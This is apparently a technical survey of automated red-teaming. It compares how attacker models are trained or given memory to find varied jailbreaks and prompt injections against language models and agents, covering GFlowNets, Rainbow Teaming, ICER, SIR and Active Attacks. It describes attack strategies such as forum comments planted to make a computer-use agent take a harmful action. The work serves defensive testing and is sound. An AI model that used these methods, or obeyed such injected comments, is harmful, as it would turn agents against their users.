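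Their untrained attacker, which mostly rephrased the supplied examples, was more varied than any trained version on both tasks. Training therefore preserved part of that variety and made it effective. This is a real gain, since 98 or 99 percent of the original attacks failed, but the goals written by the language model had already determined which kinds of failure the attacker would look for.

To show that an attacker has learned new strategies, a developer has to test it on the same goals before and after training. The developer could allow the same number of attempts each time and count how many different strategies succeed on each goal. If the attacker was trained on assigned styles, the developer would also need to test it with only the goal, to see whether it can choose among strategies or only carry out the one it is told to use.

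## Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

Novelty bonuses and strategy rewards change the attacker's reward, whereas a generative flow network (GFlowNet) changes the aim of training. The attacker learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to that prompt's reward, instead of maximising its average reward. A prompt with half the reward of another should therefore turn up half as often. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in 2021, and researchers have since used it in drug discovery, where several different candidates are more useful than a single top candidate.

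The name comes from picturing probability as water that flows through a branching network and leaves at each finished object in proportion to that object's reward. An attacker writes its prompt one token at a time, so only one path leads to each prompt, and the flow that reaches a prompt is its probability.

In the four-family example, suppose each family is a single prompt whose reward is its success rate. The rewards add up to 1.5, so the ideal shares are 13 percent for A, 20 for B, 27 for C and 40 for D, with an ASR of 43 percent. (This and the other calculations on the example are again this report's own.)

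### The trajectory-balance loss

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, brought GFlowNets to red-teaming. They train the attacker with the trajectory-balance loss:

loss = (log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

Here p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, R(x) is the prompt's reward, and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. If the loss is zero for every prompt, then p(x) = R(x) / Z, so the attacker samples prompts exactly in proportion to their reward. Nobody can compute Z directly, so it starts as a guess, and training adjusts it along with the attacker's weights.

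Suppose the attacker writes D 90 percent of the time and A 2 percent, and Z has its correct value of 1.5. For D the bracket is log(1.5 × 0.9 / 0.6), or 0.81, which is positive, so training makes D rarer even though D works best. For A the bracket is log(1.5 × 0.02 / 0.2), or −1.90, so training makes A more common. But if the guess for Z is ten times too high, both brackets rise by 2.30, so A's bracket becomes positive and training makes A rarer too.

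The reward that Lee and colleagues use has two factors:

R(x) = (toxicity score)^(1/β) × p₀(x)^(1/γ)

The toxicity score is the geometric mean of a classifier's scores for five of the target's answers, and the reference probability p₀ is higher for natural text. With β set to 0.1 and γ to 1, the reward is the toxicity score raised to the tenth power, multiplied by p₀.

### The same optimum as with a KL penalty

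If r is the logarithm of the toxicity score and γ is 1, an attacker that samples in proportion to this reward has the distribution

p ∝ p₀ × e^(r/β)

The GFlowNet's target is the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning with the log score as the reward, and Yun and colleagues derive it from that objective. The contrast between sampling and maximising therefore holds only for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, which is the version that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare with their own method in *GFlowRL*.

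So I think the claim that a GFlowNet is more diverse by construction is wrong, or at least incomplete.

The variety of attacks depends on β and on the reference model. If each family always earned a score equal to its success rate, the target distribution under Lee and colleagues' settings would match the result of ten ideal rounds of fine-tuning on successes, with 96 percent of attacks from family D and 0.01 percent from family A. With β at 1, the target would match the result of a single round, and all four families would keep at least 19 percent.

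A developer can't just set β to 1, because harmless prompts vastly outnumber working ones. Suppose there are 1,000 harmless prompts with a score of 0.01 for every working prompt with a score of 0.9, all equally natural. With β at 1, only 8 percent of the attacker's prompts would work. With β at 0.1, nearly all would work, but a prompt that scores 0.99 would be 32 times as common as one that scores 0.7.

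### Learning from stored attacks

Trajectory balance differs from REINFORCE and PPO mainly in the data it can train on. REINFORCE and PPO estimate an average over the current attacker's own prompts, so they need new prompts for each update. The trajectory-balance condition has to hold for every prompt, regardless of who wrote it or when, so the attacker can also be trained on old attacks kept in a replay buffer. This is called off-policy training. Lee and colleagues draw each training example with equal probability from the buffer or from the current attacker, which writes about half of its new prompts at a random temperature between 0.5 and 2.

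Without the buffer, most of the difference disappears. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) derive the average update that a closely related loss gives on fresh prompts. It has the same form as REINFORCE with a baseline, where the reward is log R(x) − log p(x). With the reward above, this expression equals the KL-penalised reward divided by β.

Training only on fresh prompts can also miss a collapse. If the attacker in the example writes only D, the learned Z can settle at 0.6, and the bracket for D becomes log(0.6 × 1 / 0.6), which is zero. The loss is then zero on everything the attacker writes, even though it has collapsed completely. A single stored success from A would expose the error, because the attacker now gives that prompt almost no probability. Replay can therefore preserve a rare family that an unlucky batch would otherwise eliminate, but only if the attacker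 found it at least once and the buffer kept it.

Kwon and colleagues use a buffer that holds 1,000 prompts, and they add a prompt only if its cosine similarity to the others is below 0.4. Some of the variety may therefore come from this filter rather than from proportional sampling.

### Exploring first, then fine-tuning

The attacker in the 2024 experiments was GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, first fine-tuned on 3,003 harmful prompts from public data sets. Lee and colleagues trained it against five targets: GPT-2, Dolly, Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. GFlowNet training alone produced varied and effective attacks on GPT-2 and Dolly, which had little or no safety training. The success rate was much lower on the other three targets, and Lee and colleagues suspect that successful prompts were too rare to give a steady training signal.

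The two factors of the reward were also hard to balance. Lee and colleagues list three grammatical prompts with nearly the same toxicity score, but the shortest earns more than 10^24 times the reward of the others because the reference model assigns it a much higher probability. Giving toxicity more weight would lead the attacker to write unnatural text that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic, while giving naturalness more weight would lead it to write harmless prompts.

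They added a second stage to solve this. During GFlowNet training, the code saves every new prompt with a toxicity score of at least 0.7 and a sufficiently high reference probability. The developer then resets the attacker to its starting weights and fine-tunes it on the saved prompts by maximum likelihood. This combines reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on successes, using the GFlowNet to explore and collect the data. The final attacker no longer samples in proportion to reward, because a prompt that barely passed the threshold counts as much as the best one.

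The table gives success rates for attackers trained against Gemma 2B, including on three models they had never attacked.

| Attacker | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98% | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet only | 12% | 5% | 13% | 44% |
| GFlowNet, then fine-tuning | 85% | 27% | 52% | 67% |

REINFORCE had converged on nearly a single prompt, which happened to work on Mistral too. The first stage alone did worse than a GPT-2 that had no attack training but was shown five example attacks. That baseline succeeded 18 or 27 percent of the time (the paper gives both figures). With the second stage added, attacks succeeded on 23 to 77 percent of attempts across ten unseen models. An attacker trained against Llama 2 succeeded on 65 percent of attempts against GPT-4o.

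Yun and colleagues later used a larger attacker with a similar novelty bonus, and its attacks almost always worked on Mistral 7B, so the zeros for the novelty bonus don't show that the method fails in general.

Against Llama 2, the full pipeline succeeded 63 percent of the time, with a mean cosine distance of 0.68 between prompts. Its second stage learned from 9,021 saved prompts, while PPO with the novelty bonus had found none. The second stage also made the results much less sensitive to the choice of β. Across values from 0.01 to 1, the GFlowNet alone lost either success or variety, but the fine-tuned attackers kept a good deal of both.

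GFlowNet training took 42 hours, and the fine-tuning that followed took about two. A developer with a new target can skip the GFlowNet training by rescoring the saved prompts against that target and fine-tuning on those that pass. In five tests, this worked better than using the old attacker unchanged.

Lee and colleagues also retrained Gemma 2B to refuse 1,024 prompts from each method. Retraining on the pipeline's prompts cut the success rate of the pipeline's attacks from 85 to 4 percent, while retraining on any other method's prompts left it between 81 and 92 percent. They credit the diversity of the pipeline's prompts, but the number of prompts that worked before retraining may also explain the result. About 870 of the pipeline's 1,024 prompts did, against about 120 of the GFlowNet's, and training the target to refuse prompts it already refuses changes it little. Retraining on the GFlowNet's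 prompts barely lowered even the GFlowNet's own success rate, from 11.6 to 11.1 percent.

The choice of judge also mattered. When a hate-speech classifier provided the reward for attacks on Llama 2, the attacker learned to write prompts that Llama 2 politely refused, yet the classifier still scored these exchanges between 0.72 and 0.96 in the printed examples. Llama Guard, the classifier used in the main tests on safety-trained targets, scored the same exchanges at 0.02 or less.

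### Crowding into one kind of harm

This two-stage pipeline produced the attacker from the earlier warning about cosine distance, whose six printed prompts all ask where somebody lives. Yun and colleagues argue that replay widens coverage mostly within a few easy kinds of attack. Once the attacker has found prompts with high rewards, it rarely explores regions where rewards are hard to get, so the buffer fills with similar prompts. The second stage can't correct this, because it trains only on what the first stage found. Their remedy, Active Attacks, patches the target and restarts the attacker between rounds.

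The pipeline still works on newer models. In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen3 attacker with 1.7 billion parameters against Gemma 3 4B. When the attacker was fine-tuned only on existing harmful prompts, it succeeded 8 percent of the time, and the average similarity between its prompts was 0.62. After both further stages, its success rate rose to 79 percent and the similarity fell to 0.54. The researchers didn't test the stages separately, and they name the remaining similarity as a weakness.

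The starting data matter here too. The data set that Lee and colleagues assembled leaned heavily towards hate speech, so Ozcam and colleagues removed similar prompts and added 600 of their own that use manipulation. This improved the results in both English and Turkish. On the larger Gemma 3 12B, the English attacks kept their high success rate, but the Turkish ones succeeded much less often. Ozcam and colleagues think this is probably because the Turkish prompts were more alike, but comparing two attackers in two languages isn't enough to confirm it.

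### Training without the learned constant

Two projects from 2026 blame the learned Z for much of the instability. Kwon and colleagues remove it by comparing prompts in pairs:

loss = (log[p(x₁) / p(x₂)] − log[R(x₁) / R(x₂)])²

Z is the same for both prompts, so it cancels out, and the ideal distribution doesn't change. The method also skips pairs whose rewards are within a factor of about 1.6, because such small differences may be noise from the target or the judge.

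Their other change, which does alter the distribution, replaces the reference probability in the reward with a fluency test. A prompt gets zero reward if its seven least likely tokens are too improbable on average. A fluent but unusual prompt then earns as much as a common one with the same toxicity score.

They tested this on a Qwen2.5 target with 1.5 billion parameters. Each attacker wrote 1,024 prompts, and successes with similar embeddings counted as one distinct attack. PPO found 3 distinct attacks and the older GFlowNet about 18, both with an ASR above 90 percent. The new method found 134, with an ASR of 93 percent. The *Jailbreak-R1* attacker, which hadn't trained on this target, succeeded only 7 percent of the time, but nearly all of its roughly 75 successes were distinct.

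The ablations show where the gain came from.

| Reward | Distinct attacks, learned Z | Distinct attacks, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity only | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity × reference probability | 14 | 20 |
| Toxicity with fluency test | 67 | 108 |

Replacing the reference probability with the fluency test raised the count about fivefold, while removing Z raised it by 40 to 60 percent. Skipping similar pairs raised it further, from 108 to 121. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the target distribution, as expected from the shared optimum. The pairs aren't essential, since replacing Z with the batch's mean or median gave counts of 106 and 110.

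*GFlowRL*, from Microsoft Research, also estimates Z with an average, taken over a group of attempts at the same goal. An attacker with many goals needs a separate Z for each, and an earlier method, FlowRL, trains a small network to predict it. In tests on mathematics, Liu and colleagues replaced this network's output with random numbers, and accuracy didn't fall. In FlowRL's training logs, 55 of 421 updates had gradients above a million. GRPO also subtracts a group average, so with a KL penalty it is closely related to *GFlowRL* on fresh attempts.

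In red-teaming, *GFlowRL* reached an average attack success rate of 82.5 percent on AdvBench and 79.5 percent on HarmBench with one attempt per goal. It outperformed the previous best multi-turn attacker, while FlowRL's training broke down. These rates don't measure whether the attacks were also more varied.

Kwon and colleagues count distinct attacks on models that their attacker never trained against. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, their method found 90, while the older GFlowNet found 6. But a model that had only been shown example attacks found 78, within the margin of error of their method's result.

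## Archives and strategy libraries that leave the weights unchanged

The GFlowNet attackers use stored attacks to update their weights. A developer can instead leave the weights unchanged and put the stored attacks in the attacker's prompt. A language model's output depends on its prompt as well as its weights, so changing the prompt changes the distribution over attacks. Only the stored attacks change between rounds, and deleting them returns the attacker to its original behavior.

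The memory can hold finished attacks (an archive) or descriptions of how to attack (a strategy library). Either way, the update rule must specify which entries to add, which to remove and which few to give the attacker next.

### A grid with one prompt per cell

Quality-diversity search, a branch of evolutionary computation, looks for a collection of solutions that are each good and differ from one another. MAP-Elites, a simple algorithm of this kind from 2015, divides the possible solutions into cells by features the user chooses and keeps only the best solution found so far in each cell.

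*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this to red-teaming. Its 100-cell grid crosses ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, with ten attack styles, such as role-play or misspelling. The attacker, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, rewrites stored prompts, and a second copy acts as the judge.

Suppose the search draws a stored prompt from the cell for criminal planning and role-play, and picks the cell for fraud and misspellings as the destination. The attacker rewrites the prompt twice, once to change the risk category and once to change the style. If the result's wording overlaps too much with the original's (a BLEU score of 0.6 or more), the code discards it. Otherwise the target answers it, and the judge picks the more harmful of this answer and the target's answer to the destination's current prompt. The judge repeats the comparison several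 times, with the answers in both orders, and the majority verdict is used.

If the old answer was a vague warning about scams and the new one gives real help with a fraud, the code deletes the old prompt and puts the new one in its cell. The parent and the other 98 cells don't change. If the new prompt loses, the archive stays the same. An empty cell accepts any prompt that passes the overlap check, even one that the target refused, because a failed prompt can still be a useful starting point for a later rewrite.

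The search draws parent prompts at random but is more likely to choose destination cells whose current prompts work badly.

### What the cells protect

Give each family in the four-family example one cell. However well D works, it can only ever hold one cell in four, because a D prompt competes only with other D prompts. A success from A also can't disappear through an unlucky batch, as it can in fine-tuning, since only a better A prompt can replace it. If the search sends ten attacks to each cell, the chance of at least one success is 89 percent for A and 97 percent or more for each of the others. That comes to 3.9 families on average from 40 attacks. But the untrained attacker would find 3.8 with the same number, so in this example the grid mainly beats attackers that have already collapsed. (These calculations, and the others on stored attacks below, are this report's own.)

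The protection depends on prompts belonging to the cells that hold them. In Rainbow Teaming, the code chooses the label before the attacker writes the prompt, and nothing checks afterwards that the prompt uses the assigned style. This avoids classifier errors, but one effective prompt, lightly edited, could fill many cells. Something like this happened when Samvelyan and colleagues switched off the overlap check. The archive's ASR rose from 92 to 99 percent, and its self-BLEU, which is higher when prompts are more alike, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. So competition within cells wasn't enough to keep the attacks varied. The check compares a prompt only with its parent, so similar prompts can still end up in different cells.

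The fixed grid also limits which attacks the search can find and keep. Suppose a fifth family works against the target but has no cell. The attacker never receives an instruction to write it. If a rewrite happens to use it, the code files the prompt under the requested style, and the next better prompt in that cell replaces it. Samvelyan and colleagues name the fixed categories as a limitation and suggest discovering categories automatically.

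### How well Rainbow Teaming worked

After 2,000 iterations, 92 percent of the archive's prompts worked against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98 percent worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These models were released in 2023 and 2024, so the figures are out of date.

They also aren't comparable with the ASR of a trained attacker, because each archived prompt is the best of many candidates. With the usual batch of 16 prompts per iteration, 2,000 iterations produce 32,000 candidates. The overlap check removes about 24 percent, which leaves around 243 per cell. If just 1 percent of candidates worked, independently of one another, about 91 percent of the cells would still have a working prompt. A high archive ASR is good evidence that the target has weaknesses across the grid, but it is a poor measure of how often the attacker succeeds.

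In a harder test in the same paper, the researchers generated 1,000 prompts for 100 specific harmful behaviours and counted a prompt as successful if any of four answers was harmful. Llama Guard found 66 successes across 41 behaviours, while the benchmark's own classifier found 8 across 7. PAIR, an earlier method that refines prompts for one goal at a time, did worse on both counts (14 and 1) with the same attacker model.

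Rewriting prompts across cells gave a higher ASR than writing every prompt from scratch or rewriting prompts only within their own cell. This is probably because an attack on one topic often needs only small changes to work on another.

The choice of judge mattered too. When the search replaced prompts according to Llama Guard's score instead of a comparison, the ASR measured by Llama Guard rose but the ASR measured by GPT-4 fell, which suggests that the search was exploiting the classifier. Replacements also became rare once the scores approached their maximum of 1. *RainbowPlus* (2025), however, criticises the comparisons as inefficient, and they do account for four of the seven model calls in each iteration. It also objects to keeping only one prompt per cell, since several different attacks can work in the same cell.

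Samvelyan and colleagues then patched Llama 2 7B with the prompts from 12 archives. On 300 prompts from three other archives, ASR fell from 92 to 0.3 percent. But when they reran the whole search on the patched model, 39 percent of the final prompts worked. The test on the 300 prompts greatly overestimated the patch's effect, even though those prompts came from the same method and 100 cells as the training data.

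### More memory inside the grid

In *Ruby Teaming*, Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024) add a memory cache as a third dimension of the archive, which gives the attacker cues for its next rewrite. They report an attack success rate of 74 percent and more diversity than Rainbow Teaming. The 74 percent isn't comparable with the 92 percent that Samvelyan and colleagues report from their own implementation. The memory should improve the rewrites, but it doesn't by itself give the search a new kind of attack to look for.

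The rewriting step can also add new material. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) has the attacker rewrite prompts from the point of view of a persona, such as a security expert or an ordinary user. It generates some of the personas during the run, so it could produce attacks that nobody listed in advance.

Speciation is another way to avoid a fixed grid, and Shelar and Desell (2026) use it in *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*. A speciated search generally sorts its population into groups of similar solutions, which then evolve in parallel. The groups can form around the prompts in the population, so nobody has to define them in advance, but they depend on how similarity is measured. If the measure mainly reflects topic, as sentence embeddings tend to, each species will be a topic, and all of them could use the same strategy.

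### Past attacks as worked examples

*Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* (Chin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses an archive without cells, a plain list of earlier prompt rewrites. The attacker is a 7-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning, and its targets are image generators with safety mechanisms. Given three entries from the list as examples, the attacker turns a prompt that the target has blocked into one that might get through. The resulting image must still resemble what the original prompt asked for. The list starts with three harmless examples of how to expand a caption and grows as attacks succeed or nearly succeed.

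The ICER method chooses the examples by Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance proven options against untried ones. Each example has two running totals, α for credit and β for blame, both starting at 1. Together they define a beta distribution, which describes how good the example might be. In each iteration, the code draws one random number from each example's distribution and picks the three examples with the highest draws. All three then share the credit or blame for the result.

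Suppose one example has been used in eight full successes and two complete failures, so α is 9 and β is 3. Its draws average 9/12, or 0.75. A new example's draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the new example draws the higher number 25 percent of the time. The attacker therefore keeps trying new examples without giving up the old ones. An example that always fails gets picked less and less, but the code never deletes it.

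Without cells, though, successful families can crowd the others out of the list. Suppose the list starts with the 310 successes from the first 1,000 attacks in the four-family example, and each new attack imitates a random stored success and stays in the same family. When the list is ten times as long, D's share has grown from 19 to 53 percent and A's has shrunk from 26 to 8 percent. The shift is slower than with fine-tuning on the newest successes, because the early entries stay in the list. Thompson sampling should speed it up, since it more often selects examples that have led to success.

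Chin and colleagues report that ICER outperformed seven other methods on six protected image models, and that more than 30 percent of its prompts also worked on commercial systems such as DALL·E 3 and Midjourney. We can't tell from these success and transfer results whether the playbook gained new kinds of attack or only more examples of the same kinds.

### Libraries of named strategies

A stored attack only implies its strategy, so the attacker has to work out which part made it succeed. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) criticises earlier agents for keeping memories that track successful test cases but not new attack strategies. A strategy library records each strategy in words. The usual example is AutoDAN-Turbo, a 2024 jailbreak system that builds a library of strategies from its own attempts and draws on it for later requests, so the library can grow without anyone defining a grid first.

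In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) build their library from failures. The target is an agent that operates a computer, and the attacker plants a comment in a forum thread that the agent will read while doing a job for its user. An attack counts only if the agent carries out the harmful action and still finishes the user's job. A program checks both by inspecting the machine afterwards, which avoids relying on a language-model judge that the attacker could fool.

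The attacker, Grok-4.3, starts with 11 principles written by people. Seven concern the comment's content (posing as an authority, for instance) and four concern its appearance on the page. For each task, the attacker drafts a comment, picks a few principles, rewrites the draft to apply them all, and then revises it using any principles discovered so far. If the attack fails, an analyser, also Grok-4.3, reads a short digest of what the agent did and identifies the defence that probably stopped it. It then proposes a new principle with a name, an explanation and an example. The code adds this to a library that all tasks share, removes near-duplicates and keeps the top five. Each task gets up to ten attempts and stops at the first success.

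| Share of 50 tasks broken | Fixed hand-written attack | 11 base principles | With discovered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 28% |

The attacker gets the same number of attempts in the last two columns, so the gap between them comes from the discovered principles. With 50 tasks per target, that gap is only 7 to 10 extra successes, but the principles helped against all three targets. More convincing evidence comes from a second test, in which Xiong and colleagues froze the library and gave the attacker a single attempt at each of 50 new tasks. The library raised the attacker's success rate from 28 to 48 percent on Opus 4.6, from 12 to 20 percent on Opus 4.8, and from 6 to 26 percent on Gemini. All the new tasks come from one forum and involve installing a software package, so the test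 doesn't show that the principles carry over to other settings, such as email.

It is less clear that the library contains new strategies. Xiong and colleagues describe two discovered principles in detail. In the first, the attacker predicts an error that the agent will soon run into and offers the harmful action as the fix. This is effective because the agent starts to trust the comment when the prediction comes true, but it looks like a refinement of an old principle, since the base list already included presenting the action as the fix for a common error. The second principle, phrasing the action as conditional advice, has no close counterpart in the base list. In the longer catalogue of discovered principles, several names are marked as variants of others, and all three attacks printed in full rely on the same predicted error.

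Later rounds may not add much. On Opus 4.6, SIR broke 27 tasks in an average of 1.2 attempts each, so it must have broken at least 21 on the first attempt and at most six in the nine remaining rounds. Even 21 is more than the 17 tasks that the base principles broke in up to ten attempts. The library probably grew most during the first pass through the tasks, when each failure could already help with the next task, so the results may depend on the order of the tasks, as Xiong and colleagues acknowledge. Later rounds mattered more on Opus 4.8, where the average was 3.2 attempts.

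The limit of five also means a new principle can replace an old one. The analyser ranks its proposals by predicted effectiveness, and the published algorithm doesn't record how often each one later succeeds. ICER's running totals would be easy to add.

### Archives of programs and environments

*AgenticRed* (2026) keeps an archive of whole red-teaming systems, starting with published ones and their scores. In each generation, a language model writes the code for several new systems, a benchmark scores them, and only the best stay in the archive. AgenticRed also passes a growing collection of successful and failed prompts to each new generation. A new system could in principle search in a way that no grid or list covers. But selection depends only on performance, so the remaining systems could all rely on the same trick.

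*OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses an archive divided into cells. Its frozen attacker changes the files, tools and stored memories that an agent meets during a long task. The archive keeps the best attack in each behaviour cell, where a cell groups attacks that, for example, change the same parts of the environment. New attacks start from these stored attacks as well as from the current population. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the target's model, the full method succeeded 94.7 percent of the time. Removing the archive lowered this by 3.9 points, while restricting the attacker to changing the agent's instructions lowered it by 13.1, so access to more of the environment helped more than the archive did. The ablation measured only success, though an archive of this kind should mostly improve variety.

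### New strategies or better occupants

| System | What the memory holds | What later rounds can add |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan and colleagues) | One prompt in each of 100 cells | Better prompts for the same cells |
| Ruby Teaming (Toh and colleagues) | A grid with a memory cache | Better prompts, with more cues for writing them |
| ICER (Chin and colleagues) | A growing list of past rewrites | New examples, whether or not the strategy is new |
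| SIR (Xiong and colleagues) | Up to five discovered principles | New principles, some of them close to old ones |
| *AgenticRed* | Programs and their scores | New programs, if they score well |
| OpenART Arena (Chen and colleagues) | The best attack in each behaviour cell | Better attacks and new combinations of changes |
| *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* | Attacks sorted by harm and style, plus trained weights | Better attacks for 154 fixed combinations |

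The last system combines an archive with weight training. It sorts stored attacks by kind of harm and style, then uses them to train the four specialised attackers described earlier. The sorting keeps one easy style from filling the training data, as can happen with an ordinary replay buffer. After training, the attackers don't need to look up stored attacks, because an attacker that has learned a style can write a new prompt for any harm in its share of the grid.

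In systems that can add to their library, the library can grow without the attacker discovering anything new. To check for discovery, a developer could label each new entry using an independent catalogue of techniques, or remove the entry and see whether any task becomes unbreakable. Xiong and colleagues come close to the second test by adding their two principles one at a time against targets that weren't used to find them. The principle about predicted errors raised success from 10 to 16 percent on Opus 4.8 and from 8 to 18 percent on Gemini. The principle about conditional advice raised it to 14 and 12 percent, respectively. Each gain is only two to five tasks.

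### Memory compared with new weights

The same experiment would be hard to run on a fine-tuned attacker. Restoring earlier weights undoes everything the attacker has learned since, whereas a developer can add or remove a single library entry. People can also read the entries, which makes it easier to spot a bad lesson learned from a judge's mistake. After the target is patched, however, someone has to retest the entries. Rainbow Teaming stores the target's old answers along with the prompts, so a harmful answer from before the patch could keep an outdated prompt in its cell and block a weaker attack that still works.

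Leaving the weights unchanged also lets the developer use a closed model as the attacker. Xiong and colleagues, for example, use Grok-4.3 through a commercial service. But a closed model may refuse to help. Chin and colleagues chose a small open model partly because they expected the safety filters of commercial models to interfere.

Red-teaming can be expensive even without training the attacker. A Rainbow Teaming run took 14,000 batched model calls and typically about two days on a large GPU cluster. For SIR, writing the attacks for all 50 tasks costs about 1 dollar and analysing the failures at most 10 dollars a round, while running the target Claude agents costs 150 to 250 dollars a round. When the target is this expensive to run, the total cost depends far more on the number of attempts than on how the attacker learns. With a cheap target, the choice of attacker can matter more, because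 a trained attacker writes each attack in a single model call, while SIR makes four.

Memory also has to fit into the prompt. ICER shows the attacker three examples, SIR at most five discovered principles and Rainbow Teaming a single parent prompt. However large the archive, an entry affects what the attacker writes only if the selection rule picks it. A longer prompt would help only as far as the model can use it, which is the objection *Red-TTT* raises against frozen attackers.

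A library is also limited by the model's own ability. It can suggest something the attacker wouldn't have thought of, but it can't make the attacker good at it. In Tava's first study, training took small attackers from almost no successes to well over half of the held-out requests, and written advice alone probably wouldn't have done the same. Direct comparisons are mixed. The trained *Jailbreak-R1* attacker beat AutoDAN-Turbo's library on both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, while AutoPI, an untrained model with a good catalogue, used more techniques successfully than its trained competitors. A library has the advantage when a better model comes out, because the developer can give the new model the same text on the first day. Chin and colleagues designed ICER so that other language models can replace the attacker, but a trained attacker's new weights are specific to the model they came from.

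## Continuing the same attacker or restarting it after each round

By the time the developer patches the target, the attacker has usually developed repetitive patterns, such as beginning almost every attack with the same four words. The developer can keep training this attacker against the patched target, which preserves both its skill and these patterns, or restart from its original weights, which removes both.

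Most training loops keep training the same attacker from round to round. Liu and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, for example, train a small set of added weights (an adapter) in each round, merge it into the attacker, and start the next round from the merged model.

### What can be reset

A training run holds more than the attacker's weights, and the developer can reset each part separately.

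The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to set the size of its steps. Tava warns that many steps with a new optimiser can move the attacker far from the version that wrote the training data. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) found that resetting the optimiser had almost no effect on agents learning video games and simulated robot control, because the averages fill up again quickly. But those agents trained for tens or hundreds of thousands of steps between resets. One of Tava's attacker updates has at most 64 steps, so a fresh optimiser probably matters more there.

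The replay buffer holds past attacks and the rewards they earned against the target before it was patched. After the patch, some of those rewards are wrong, and an attacker that trains on them learns to write attacks that no longer work. The developer can empty the buffer, or rerun the stored attacks on the patched target and correct the rewards.

The developer uses the stock of successful prompts to patch targets, so restarting the attacker doesn't require deleting it, even if it contains the same texts. If training uses a KL penalty, the developer can also replace the reference model.

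### The four families after a patch

Suppose the developer fine-tunes the attacker in the four-family example on its successes for five rounds, which raises D's share to 73 percent. The developer then patches the target so that D works only 5 percent of the time. The table, calculated for this report, shows how the old attacker and a fresh one change as both train on their successes against the patched target.

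| Rounds since the patch | Attacker | A | B | C | D | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Continuing | 1% | 7% | 19% | 73% | 14% |
| 0 | Fresh | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | Continuing | 2% | 15% | 56% | 27% | 29% |
| 1 | Fresh | 31% | 35% | 31% | 2% | 30% |
| 5 | Continuing | 0.2% | 8% | 92% | 0% | 39% |
| 5 | Fresh | 4% | 25% | 71% | 0% | 37% |

The patch cuts the continuing attacker's ASR from 54 to 14 percent, because nearly three quarters of its attacks belong to the blocked family. One round later, the two attackers' ASRs are less than a percentage point apart, but the continuing attacker now writes C more than half the time, while the fresh one divides its attacks almost evenly among A, B and C. A developer who tracked only ASR would miss this difference. It is even larger in the first batch after the patch, when the fresh attacker finds about 80 successes from A per 1,000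 attacks and the continuing one finds about two.

How much a restart helps depends on the patch. If D still worked more than 24 percent of the time, the continuing attacker would have the higher ASR from the start. The example also assumes that both attackers are equally good at each family. If the fresh attacker were only half as good at all of them, it would start at 13 percent, just below the continuing one.

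### Active Attacks

Yun and colleagues designed Active Attacks to patch the target and restart the attacker between rounds. The attacker is a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, which they first fine-tune on public collections of harmful prompts. It trains against the target with a GFlowNet loss for 1,000 steps, and the code saves the prompts that work. They then fine-tune the target to refuse everything collected so far, discard the attacker and its replay buffer, and train a new attacker against the patched target. The easy attacks no longer earn a reward, so the new attacker has to find different ones. After five attackers and four patches, they fine-tune one last attacker on the prompts collected from all five.

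The main baseline is the two-stage GFlowNet pipeline of Lee and colleagues, which trains one attacker for all 5,000 steps against a fixed target. Yun and colleagues used each method's prompts to patch copies of four targets with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The defence rate is the share of attacks that fail, averaged over the four targets and three runs on each.

| Prompts used for the patch | Defence rate against all six attack sets | Against Active Attacks only |
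|---|---|---|
| No patch | 39.6% | 11.3% |
| Model shown five examples | 52.3% | 17.3% |
| Model fine-tuned on public prompts | 55.8% | 23.3% |
| REINFORCE | 81.5% | 45.0% |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 82.9% | 51.5% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% | 71.9% |
| Active Attacks | 99.7% | 99.6% |

Without the two attack sets that almost never work even on an unpatched target, the GFlowNet's average falls to 87 percent and the public prompts' average falls to 34 percent, while Active Attacks stays at 99.7 percent (this report's calculation).

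In the earlier cross-attack comparison, the 31.28 percent was for Active Attacks and the 0.07 percent for the GFlowNet, both on the smallest target. Over all four targets, the figures are 28 and 0.2 percent, so the gap doesn't depend on one model. Ranking by ASR on unpatched targets would have put the GFlowNet first, because its attacks worked 97 percent of the time and those of Active Attacks 89 percent.

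Active Attacks also found more kinds of harm. For the smallest target, Yun and colleagues print six prompts per method. Those from Active Attacks fall into 6 of the classifier's 11 hazard categories, while those from REINFORCE, the novelty bonus and the GFlowNet each stay within one. Active Attacks may cover more categories, since six prompts can show at most six. Some of the labels are doubtful, though. The examples for Gemma include a question about Spanish law on assault and a request for a senator's phone number, which the target began to answer with the senator's official website.

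Variety rose each round and levelled off after five rounds. Patching added 1 hour and 18 minutes to about 22.5 hours of attacker training, an increase of 6 percent. The restarts added almost no time because the five attackers split the 5,000 steps that the GFlowNet used for a single attacker.

### How much the restarts contributed

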